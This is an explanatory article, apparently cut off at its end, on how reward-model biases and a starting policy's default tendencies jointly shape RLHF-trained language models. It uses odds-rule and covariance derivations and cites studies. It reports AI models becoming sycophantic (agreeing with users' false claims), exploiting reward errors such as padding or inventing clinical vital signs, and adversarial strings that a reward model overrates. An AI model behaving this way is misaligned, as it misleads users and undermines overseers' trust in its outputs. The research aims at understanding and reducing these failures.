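# Matching a reward model's biases to the default tendencies of the policy it trains

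## How a reward model and a starting policy together shape the trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more common. The scores only approximate what the developers want, and they can be too high for some kinds of answer and too low for others. The trained model's behaviour depends both on these scores and on the habits the language model already had before RLHF.

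### From comparisons to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a three-step process that starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. For example, given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and a plant-breeding treaty. Developers first fine-tune the model on sample questions and answers until it replies like an assistant. They then collect comparisons and train the reward model. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favor answers that scored well. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set this pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 sample answers,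 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Researchers call the language model in the last step the policy. For any prompt, it gives every possible answer some probability. The starting policy is the policy before that step begins.

The reward model is usually a language model too, often a copy of the fine-tuned one, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

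P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. The difference r(a) − r(b) is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters choose a over b. If they choose a 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and well-fitted scores differ by log 4, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

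### Default tendencies and reward biases

A default tendency is how often the starting policy shows some behaviour. For example, before any reward model has scored their answers, one model may give long answers to one in five questions and another to four in five.

A reward bias is a systematic difference, linked to some feature of the answer, between the reward model's score and the true reward (the score an answer would get if someone could measure the intended goal perfectly). Agreement with the user is a familiar example of such a feature. When a user states something false, a reply that corrects the mistake deserves the higher score, but the reward model may favor one that agrees if raters tended to pick replies that went along with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as this habit of affirming a user's stance even against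 the facts. In an extreme case, after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed a user's claim to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such replies when it puts too much weight on sounding supportive.

A policy's default tendency and a reward model's bias can each exist without the other. For example, a policy can ramble even when rambling isn't rewarded, and a reward model can overrate long answers even when the policy it trains writes short ones.

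### The objective and its solution

Training on the score alone would drive the policy towards whatever scored highest, including answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors. Lambert lists some of the results: repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. Developers therefore usually penalize the policy for moving away from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty. To compute it, they sample answers from the new policy, divide each answer's new probability by its starting probability, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows fast when the new policy favours answers that the starting policy almost never gave. Most RLHF still uses this penalty in 2026, though many developers drop it when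 they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

For a single prompt, write π₀ for the starting policy and π for any candidate policy. The objective is:

maximize: average of r(y) over answers y drawn from π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β is the pressure. The larger it is, the less the penalty weighs and the further the policy moves. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse.)

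This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to reach it. Multiply the objective by −β, so that the task becomes one of minimizing, and write the KL term out as an average:

minimize: average over π of [ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β r(y) ]

Now define a new distribution, π₁, by reweighting the starting policy:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π₁ into the brackets turns them into log(π(y) / π₁(y)) − log Z, whose average is KL(π ‖ π₁) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is π₁. The trained policy is therefore proportional to the starting policy times exp(β × reward).

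In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces this result to control theory in the 2000s and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

The starting policy remains in the solution as a multiplier, so an answer with a starting probability of zero keeps a probability of zero however well it would score, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers have equal scores, training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities, however strong the optimization pressure. If the starting policy gave one of them a hundred times as often as the other, the ideal trained policy does too.

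### The odds rule

The same algebra gives a rule for whole behaviours. Take two answers, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. Z cancels:

π₁(a) / π₁(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp(β (r(a) − r(b)))

Next, sort all answers to a prompt into those that show a behaviour and those that do not. Suppose that the answers showing it all get one score, and that this score is d higher than the one all the others get. Adding up the probabilities on each side gives:

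odds of the behaviour after training = odds before training × exp(βd)

Suppose the starting policy writes long answers 20% of the time, so the odds of a long answer are 1 to 4. If exp(βd) is 4, training changes the odds to 4 to 4, and half of the answers are long.

A moderate preference among raters is enough to produce a factor of 4. At a pressure of β = 1, it takes a score gap of 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula assigns when raters prefer the long answer 80% of the time. Raising the pressure raises the factor to the power β, so the same preference can make the model give long answers almost every time. At β = 2 the factor is 16 and long answers reach 80%, and at β = 5 it is 1,024 and they exceed 99%.

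The rule also shows how much the starting policy matters. The table shows the effect of the same reward bias on policies with different defaults, first when the bias favours the behaviour and then when it goes against it.

| Share before training | After a factor of 4 | After a factor of ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96% |

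Multiplying a behaviour's odds by 4 raises its rate by 30 percentage points if it starts at 20%, but by just under 3 points if it starts at 1%.

Odds, rather than percentages, are the natural unit because of how the KL divergence grows as probability moves from one class of answers to another. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training on noisy rewards, derives that the slope of this growth equals the change in log-odds so far. For each unit of probability moved to the favoured class, the expected reward rises by d and the KL penalty rises by 1/β times that slope. The best policy is the one where these two rates are equal, which happens when the log-odds have moved by βd.

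In practice, scores vary both among answers with the behaviour and among those without it, since some long answers are bad and some short ones are excellent. The exact factor by which the odds of the behaviour change is then the average of exp(βr) among answers with the behaviour, divided by the average among those without it. If the scores are spread in the same way in both groups, this reduces to exp(βd), where d is the difference between the two mean scores (the reward gap). If the spreads differ, the reward gap can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues warn that rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation pressure (β) grows. Suppose that 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 5, while every correcting answer scores 1. Correcting answers have a much higher mean score (1 versus 0.05), yet the odds of agreement are multiplied by 0.91 at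 β = 1 and by about 30 at β = 2.

### How training approaches the solution

Nobody can compute π₁ directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Policy-gradient methods approach it by sampling. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of those that scored above average and lowers the rest. These methods differ mostly in how they estimate the average. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional model to estimate it and caps how much an answer's probability can usefully change in one update. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer with the mean score of the others drawn for the same prompt, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes a similar comparison within the group of answers to that prompt.

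GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with the KL penalty, these updates move the policy towards π₁. But Shapira and colleagues expect PPO to approximate the formula only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model. Rare behaviours are particularly difficult because an update can only reward what the policy writes. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, 92% of groups of eight answers won't contain it, so a run that stops early may leave it well below the share that the odds rule predicts.

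Light penalties bring a different problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that under high pressure a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and that training then tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, which are easy to represent. With no penalty, the optimum is the top-scoring answer, and the policy's final behaviour depends on when training stops. Even so, Lambert describes evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers is inherently somewhat resistant to forgetting, so dropping the penalty does not erase the starting policy at once.

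Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy, by drawing N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. This also reweights the starting policy, but by rank. Shapira and colleagues prove that an answer's weight depends only on the fraction of the starting policy's answers that it matches or beats. If 20% of answers are long and every long answer outscores every short one, best-of-3 returns a long answer 49% of the time, whether the gap in scores is 0.1 or 10. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, whereas exp(βd) has no upper limit.

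Best-of-N therefore stays fairly close to the starting policy. Its KL distance from that policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, about 1.8 for N = 16, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true distance levels off while this bound keeps rising. However, best-of-N is not the most efficient way to raise the score for a given distance. In an example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), ordinary best-of-N falls short of the best available trade-off between score and distance until N reaches about 50. A softer variant, which chooses randomly among the N answers but favors higher scores, approaches the ideal distribution at a rate of 1/N.

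### The question and four answers to it

In the odds rule, the reward model and the pressure determine the factor, and the starting policy determines the odds that the factor multiplies. Together they determine the result, but not whether it is good. A rise in long answers from 20% to 50% is an improvement if half the questions call for long answers, but a fault if only one in ten does. This raises the question of whether a reward model's bias helps or harms depending on the habits of the policy it trains, and whether a bias against those habits can correct them.

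One view is that a reward bias is harmful whatever the starting policy, because a policy trained hard enough will exploit any error in the scores. A second view is that the harm depends on what the starting policy already produces, specifically whether the unwanted behaviour covaries with high scores among its answers. A third is that opposite biases can correct each other, so a complementary bias, which pushes a behaviour from its default share of answers towards the share it ought to have, is useful. A fourth is that a reward model and its policy should share an origin, because a reward model is most reliable when judging answers from a model like itself.

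## The view that a reward model's bias is harmful whatever the policy

People who build reward models usually test them without training a policy. The standard measure is ranking accuracy. Each test prompt comes with one answer people preferred and one or more they rejected, and the measure is how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. RewardBench, a widely used public test, reports this figure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that the measure is popular largely because it needs only people's preferences, not the true reward, and that it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. If a bias does harm whichever policy it trains, it makes sense to find and fix errors in the scores without considering the policy.

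There is a practical case for correcting a reward model's bias regardless of the policy. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another* that the same reward models are also used for best-of-N sampling, filtering training data and automated red-teaming (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave). Correcting the scores improves all of these at once, without changes or even access to the training procedure. A correction tuned to one policy may have to be redone for the next.

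### Why more pressure makes reward errors matter more

There is also a mathematical case. The ideal trained policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(βr(y)), so its most probable answer is the one with the largest value of

r(y) + (1/β) · log π₀(y)

The reward model's score has full weight in determining which answers the trained policy favors, while the starting policy's tendencies have weight 1/β, where β is the optimization pressure. As β grows, the score increasingly determines the outcome. If the highest-scoring answer is a bad one that the reward model overrates, any policy that can produce it will converge on it under enough pressure.

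Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a simple case. The starting policy gives a bad answer with probability ε and a good one otherwise, and the reward model scores the bad answers γ points higher. By the odds rule, bad answers make up half of the trained policy's output when

β = (1/γ) · log((1 − ε)/ε)

With a gap of one point, that takes a pressure of 4.6 if one answer in a hundred is bad, and 13.8 if one in a million is. Making bad answers 10,000 times rarer only triples the pressure needed, and it makes the error much harder to notice. If the bad answers are truly one point worse than the good ones, the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is 4ε, or four millionths in the rarer case.

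To see this in a real model, Dandapanthula and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, answer trivia questions after the user had voiced a wrong belief. They considered only the correct answer and the user's, and the model gave the user's 3.1% of the time. Reweighting its answers with a judge that rewarded agreement, at β = 4, raised the error rate to 37.7%. (They computed this from the formula and did not train the model.)

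In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small model to write clinical notes from doctor–patient conversations, with a language model as the judge of completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, including invented ones. Before training, the researchers tried to repair the judge by having another model rewrite its scoring instructions based on eight graded notes. When those notes came from the starting policy, the repair failed. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality, as rated by a stronger model, fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight notes came from a distribution that gave more weight to notes a trained policy might favour, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose slightly to 0.658.

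This is good evidence for repairing the scores, since the better repair removed the harm with the same number of labels. The researchers repaired the judge in isolation, but they could only find its error by sampling from a policy already optimized against it.

### Biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for previously reported biases and some new biases. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose models were trained with the same method from different base models, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small text-understanding network.

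The length test used correct answers to school maths problems, which a model padded from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result. It measured how often each reward model scored the padded correct answer above a wrong one of ordinary length. The overconfidence test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and measured the loss of accuracy. The answer-order test moved the correct option between positions A and D. The sycophancy test added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt, using only questions that the reward model ranked correctly without it.

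| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Spread across positions A–D (points) | Sides with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 27.7 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 17.2 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 7.8 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 10.8 | 58% |
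| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 7.6 | 31% |

(The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, on maths questions.)

DeBERTa rewards padding so strongly that it does well only when the correct answer is long. But the four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the old preference for long answers, penalize padding enough to rank some wrong answers above correct ones.

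The reward models also mostly favoured the confident version of a wrong answer, though a hedge ought to raise its score. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the confident one only 2.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues also labelled correct answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could rank correctly. The correlations ranged from about zero to 0.35.

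The last bias is toward the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable that model found an answer than the other nine did, a rough measure of whether the answer sounds like that model. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. A policy that writes in a favoured style would score higher without writing any better.

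Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, took the difference as a direction for wordiness, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on concise ones held steady. The same method cut the average penalty for hedging to nearly zero in every model except DeBERTa, where the penalty became a small bonus. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The method could not reduce sycophantic agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs.

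Fein and colleagues measured these scores carefully but did not train policies on them. They did test best-of-64 selection on maths problems, where removing the wordiness direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain was small for a bias that looked large in the table, probably because the 64 candidates differed much less in length than the padded and concise answers did.

### How far a flawed reward can take a policy

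Errors limit what optimization can achieve even when they follow no pattern. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that the true reward first rises with the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, then levels off or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how this depends on the amount of comparison data behind the reward model. They treat the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL distance allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

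σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The square root appears because the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean. A policy at KL distance K can pick the best of about e^K answers. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The smaller of e^K and 2pM limits how much true reward the policy can gain. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimization can't increase true reward and may exploit the reward model's errors instead.

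More data raises this ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and training much smaller ones on its choices. They selected answers by best-of-N, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the peak true reward followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while √M did much worse (0.803).

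The ceiling holds for every starting policy in their model, which is consistent with the view that a reward model's flaws matter whichever policy it trains. But their model assumes that the starting policy's choices are unrelated to the true reward, so it can't show whether some default tendencies protect a policy better than others.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the harm from errors in the reward model's scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as errors get larger.

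Their proof builds a policy that defeats the penalty. Take all the answers that score above some high threshold t, and raise their combined probability to c/t. Each scores at least t, so this adds roughly c or more to the average score. If the starting policy produced such answers with probability q(t), the KL cost is approximately

(c/t) · log((c/t) / q(t))

The table gives this quantity for a gain of c = 10, first with a heavy tail, q(t) = 1/t³, and then with a light tail, q(t) = exp(−t).

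| Threshold t | New probability of extreme answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 always requires a KL divergence of about 10, whereas with the heavy tail the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. In the last row, the policy behaves normally 99.999% of the time and otherwise gives an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. Its average score has risen by 10, but its true reward has hardly changed. A larger penalty doesn't help, because a higher threshold always gives the same gain with less divergence. In the earlier formula, Z is infinite at every β above zero, so the ideal policy π₁ does not exist.

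A result in the same paper weakens the large-β argument, because it implies that high pressure on an imperfect reward is not harmful in itself. If the score r is the true reward V plus an error X, then exp(βr) = exp(βV) · exp(βX). When X is light-tailed and independent of V among the starting policy's answers, exp(βX) does not affect the distribution of V, and the true reward rises as if the scores contained no error.

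Independence is a strong condition, though. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every level of quality but is large for mediocre answers and absent for the rest. Suppose true reward has a standard normal distribution, and only answers between −1 and 1 get noise, with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for ever higher scores then never raises the average true reward above 1, because mediocre answers with large positive noise outnumber excellent answers among the highest scores.

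Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they examined. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They think that the falls in true reward seen elsewhere come from dependence between error and quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that when the reward is deliberately made heavy-tailed, the true reward (as judged by a stronger evaluator) rises and then collapses under a KL penalty. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as one case, kept the true reward more closely linked to the heavy-tailed one. Heavy tails are therefore a hazard for future reward models.

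### Whether ranking accuracy predicts the trained policy

If reward errors did similar harm everywhere, the reward model with the fewest ranking errors should train the best policy. The evidence for this is weak. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 96.6% on RewardBench with two much smaller ones that scored 89.0% and 86.7%. The researchers had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on those pairs. Llama-3-8B trained with the large reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.6% against a reference model. With the two small ones, it reached 44.5% and 44.0% once the researchers subtracted a simple length penalty from their scores. Three reward models and two policies are too few to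 establish a general rule, and the large reward model did better on some other measures.

*R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 between reward model accuracy and performance after RLHF on three benchmarks. On the first, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any correlation is hard to detect. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores track quality overall, but that a higher score does not reliably give a better policy. In its experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, whereas training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.

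Defenders of the view can reply that accuracy is a crude test, and that a better one could still be run without a policy. *R-Align* offers some support. Its reward models write out reasons for their verdicts, and a measure that also checks those reasons had a 0.95 correlation with later performance on the benchmark where accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.37. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts the results of best-of-N and PPO better than other benchmarks do. The weak correlations are therefore stronger evidence against ranking accuracy than against testing reward models by themselves.

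### Averages that hide opposite biases

Another difficulty with measuring a bias by itself is that the result depends on which kinds of stereotype are averaged together. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models pairs of sentences, one continuing a short text with a stereotype and the other with its opposite. An earlier Skywork model was close to neutral overall, choosing the anti-stereotypical sentence in 49% of 2,123 pairs, but the rate was 36% for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race and 60% for religion. The religion result could be due to chance, since it comes from only 78 pairs.

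A developer who saw only the average would conclude that there was nothing to fix. But a policy trained mostly on gender-related prompts would be exposed to a clear bias, and one trained mostly on race-related prompts would be exposed to the opposite bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any policies, so it is unknown how much of this would carry over to a trained policy.

Better benchmark scores don't remove the problem. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and at −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes, though the negative correlation could be due to chance. Even two tests of the same bias can give different results. ArmoRM, another open reward model, showed no detectable preference between male and female pronouns, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models studied closely.

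Fein and colleagues' answer-order results vary in a similar way. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths questions differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last in a list of answers, but the order made no difference on a set of mixed reasoning tasks. A reward model's bias is thus always relative to some collection of prompts and answers, and in training the policy supplies the answers.

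### What the starting policy still has to supply

The large-β argument depends on the starting policy in the same way. No amount of pressure can produce an answer that the starting policy never gives, and producing a very improbable answer can take far more pressure than is practical.

Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that Starling would overrate. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own answers, but Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. By the odds rule, the string would need a pressure of about 700 to become as likely as an average answer. Long before the pressure got that high, the policy would have settled on ordinary answers with high scores. In the trivia experiment, by contrast, the model already agreed with the user's mistake 3.1% of the time, so with a gap of one point, a pressure of 3.4 would raise that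 to one half.

Shang and colleagues prove a related result for policy-gradient training without a KL penalty. If two reward functions disagree only on a certain set of answers, two policies trained from the same start, one on each function, stay close for any fixed length of training, provided the starting probability of those answers is small enough. This holds even if training uses exact gradients, which take every rare answer into account, because each answer's effect on the policy's update is proportional to its probability. The proof covers a simplified policy and a single prompt. The starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so rare errors can still affect the policy in long training. Shang and colleagues also propose versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm.

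The shape of the reward distribution's tail also depends on whose outputs the reward model is scoring. When Kwa and colleagues had the Starling reward model score random strings of tokens, one test left open the possibility of a heavy tail, but they found no sign of one when it scored Llama's answers.

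## The view that harm depends on what the starting policy already produces

Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much RLHF changes any behaviour, based on what the starting policy produces. In their account, an unwanted behaviour spreads when it is overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring answers. The same reward model can therefore cause harm with one starting policy but not with another.

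### The covariance theorem

Take one prompt, and let g(y) be 1 if answer y shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The ideal trained policy gives y the probability π₀(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z, so the behaviour's rate after training is the average of g · exp(βr) over the starting policy's answers, divided by Z. Z is itself the average of exp(βr) over the same answers. Subtracting the starting rate, which is the average of g, and putting everything over Z gives

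change in rate = [ avg(g · exp(βr)) − avg(g) · avg(exp(βr)) ] / Z

The expression in brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

change in rate = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

This is Shapira and colleagues' first theorem. It also holds if g is a graded measure, such as how strongly an answer agrees with the user. Every average in the formula is over the starting policy's answers, so a developer could in principle calculate the result of ideal training beforehand from a sample of answers and their scores. The true reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the theorem predicts which way a behaviour will move but not whether the change is harmful, which depends on the target share.

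### How the default rate limits the change

Let p be the default rate of the behaviour, m₁ the average of exp(βr) among answers that show it, and m₀ the average among the rest. The theorem becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the policy is evenly split, 0.16 when p is 20% or 80%, and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%. Shapira and colleagues apply this to factual knowledge. When a model has very high confidence in a fact, its answer stays almost the same whatever the user suggests, so p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is hardly any sycophancy to amplify.

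The same factor limits how far a reward bias can correct a bad habit. Multiplying the odds of the habit by ¼ lowers its rate from 80% to 50%, but only from 99% to 96%, because so few of the policy's answers avoid the habit. Lowering the rate from 99% to 50% takes a factor of 1/99, which is about 3.3 times as much pressure on a log scale.

Z also depends on p, so the effect isn't symmetrical around p = 50%. The factor of ¼ lowers a default of 80% by 30 percentage points but a default of 20% by only 14, although p(1 − p) is the same for both. The largest drop this factor can cause is from two-thirds to one-third.

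### The reward gap under weak pressure

When β is small, exp(βr) is approximately 1 + βr and Z is close to 1. The theorem then simplifies to

change in rate ≈ β · Cov(g, r) = β · p(1 − p) · d

where d is the reward gap. Under weak pressure, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher mean score than answers that don't. This gives developers a cheap test: they can sample answers from the starting policy, sort them by behaviour and compare two averages.

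Predicting the change over many prompts requires averaging the covariances, which gives more weight to prompts on which the policy is undecided. Suppose that on nine of ten prompts, correcting answers score half a point higher and the policy agrees with the user only 1% of the time. On the tenth, agreeing answers score one point higher and the policy is evenly split. The tenth prompt contributes 0.25 to the sum and the other nine together contribute −0.045, so agreement rises overall. Counting the prompts on which agreeing answers score higher would wrongly predict a fall.

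Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the gap equals the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer, over pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. A few lopsided pairs can therefore outweigh many close ones. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the gap is about −0.09.

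The average is over answers that the starting policy writes, so two policies that agree with users in different ways, one bluntly and one with caveats, could have different gaps even with the same raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the gap is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception in it.

### Why strong pressure can reverse the direction

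The mean gap determines only the initial direction of change. At any later point, the derivative of the behaviour's rate with respect to β is Cov(g, r), computed over answers from the policy at that β. High-scoring answers make up a growing share of the output as β increases, so answers that were initially too rare to affect the mean can come to dominate their group.

This doesn't require extreme scores. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations s₁ and s₀, the logarithm of the factor that multiplies the odds is

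βd + β²(s₁² − s₀²)/2

The second term grows faster than the first. Suppose agreeing answers score half a point lower on average than correcting answers, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.5 for correcting answers. Agreement then falls below its default rate at pressures under 1.33 and rises above it at higher pressures. So the approximately normal scores that Kwa and colleagues found in Starling don't rule out this kind of reversal.

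A developer who relies on the reward gap should therefore also compare the spread of the scores or, better, estimate m₁ and m₀ at the pressure they intend to use. Estimating these averages becomes harder as β grows, because a few sampled answers then determine both.

### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N has a theorem of the same form. Let U(y) be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that y matches or beats. An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and it could be any of the N draws. Ignoring ties, this gives

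change in rate = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

For a yes-or-no behaviour, p(1 − p) appears here too, multiplied by N and by the difference between the two groups' averages of U^(N−1). When N = 2, the two draws differ in behaviour with probability 2p(1 − p). If an agreeing answer beats a correcting one with probability q, the rate of agreement changes by 2p(1 − p)(q − ½). If that rate starts at 50% and q = 90%, it rises to 70%.

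Best-of-N ignores the size of score differences, so it can move a behaviour in the opposite direction from KL-penalized training. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0.2 and the tenth scores −5. Agreeing answers then average 0.32 less than correcting ones, so training under weak pressure reduces agreement, but best-of-2 increases it. Best-of-N experiments take much less compute than training runs and are good but imperfect evidence of what training would do.

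### Measured gaps and sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on factual questions where the user either tentatively suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to support the user's stance in 64 answers and to put accuracy first in another 64. They scored the answers with three public reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

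Each of the three reward models gave agreeing answers a higher mean score than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. Whether such a reward model makes a policy more sycophantic overall depends on which prompts the policy sometimes answers by agreeing and sometimes by correcting.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different policy, a version of Llama 3 that had not yet been through RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. They also found more sycophancy in a public PPO-trained version of the same model, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison pools all the prompts and doesn't isolate the effect of the measured gaps.

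The results support the prediction about direction. They don't test the dependence on the default rate, because writing 64 answers of each kind fixes p at one half for every prompt. The best-of-N runs did use the policy's natural answers, but Shapira and colleagues grouped the results only by the sign of the gap and didn't compare prompts where p was near one half with prompts where it was near zero or one. The instructions could also have affected the gap, because an answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been scoring this style as well as the agreement.

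The gaps in the experiment came from one model's answers but predicted the direction of change for another model, which counts slightly against the view. If that is typical, the sign of the gap depends mainly on the reward model and the prompt, and the policy mostly determines the size of the change.

Earlier results on sycophancy were mixed, which fits the view that the effect depends on more than the reward model's preference training. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes both increased with further optimization. Yet best-of-N with the same reward model made one base model less likely to repeat mistakes or to give in to a user's wrong answer. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties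 Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found that best-of-N with Starling did not increase sycophantic feedback. They suggest this may be because Starling learned from AI-generated comparisons. Neither study measured reward gaps in the way the theorem requires, so their results don't establish why the effect varies.

### Predictions tested in full training runs

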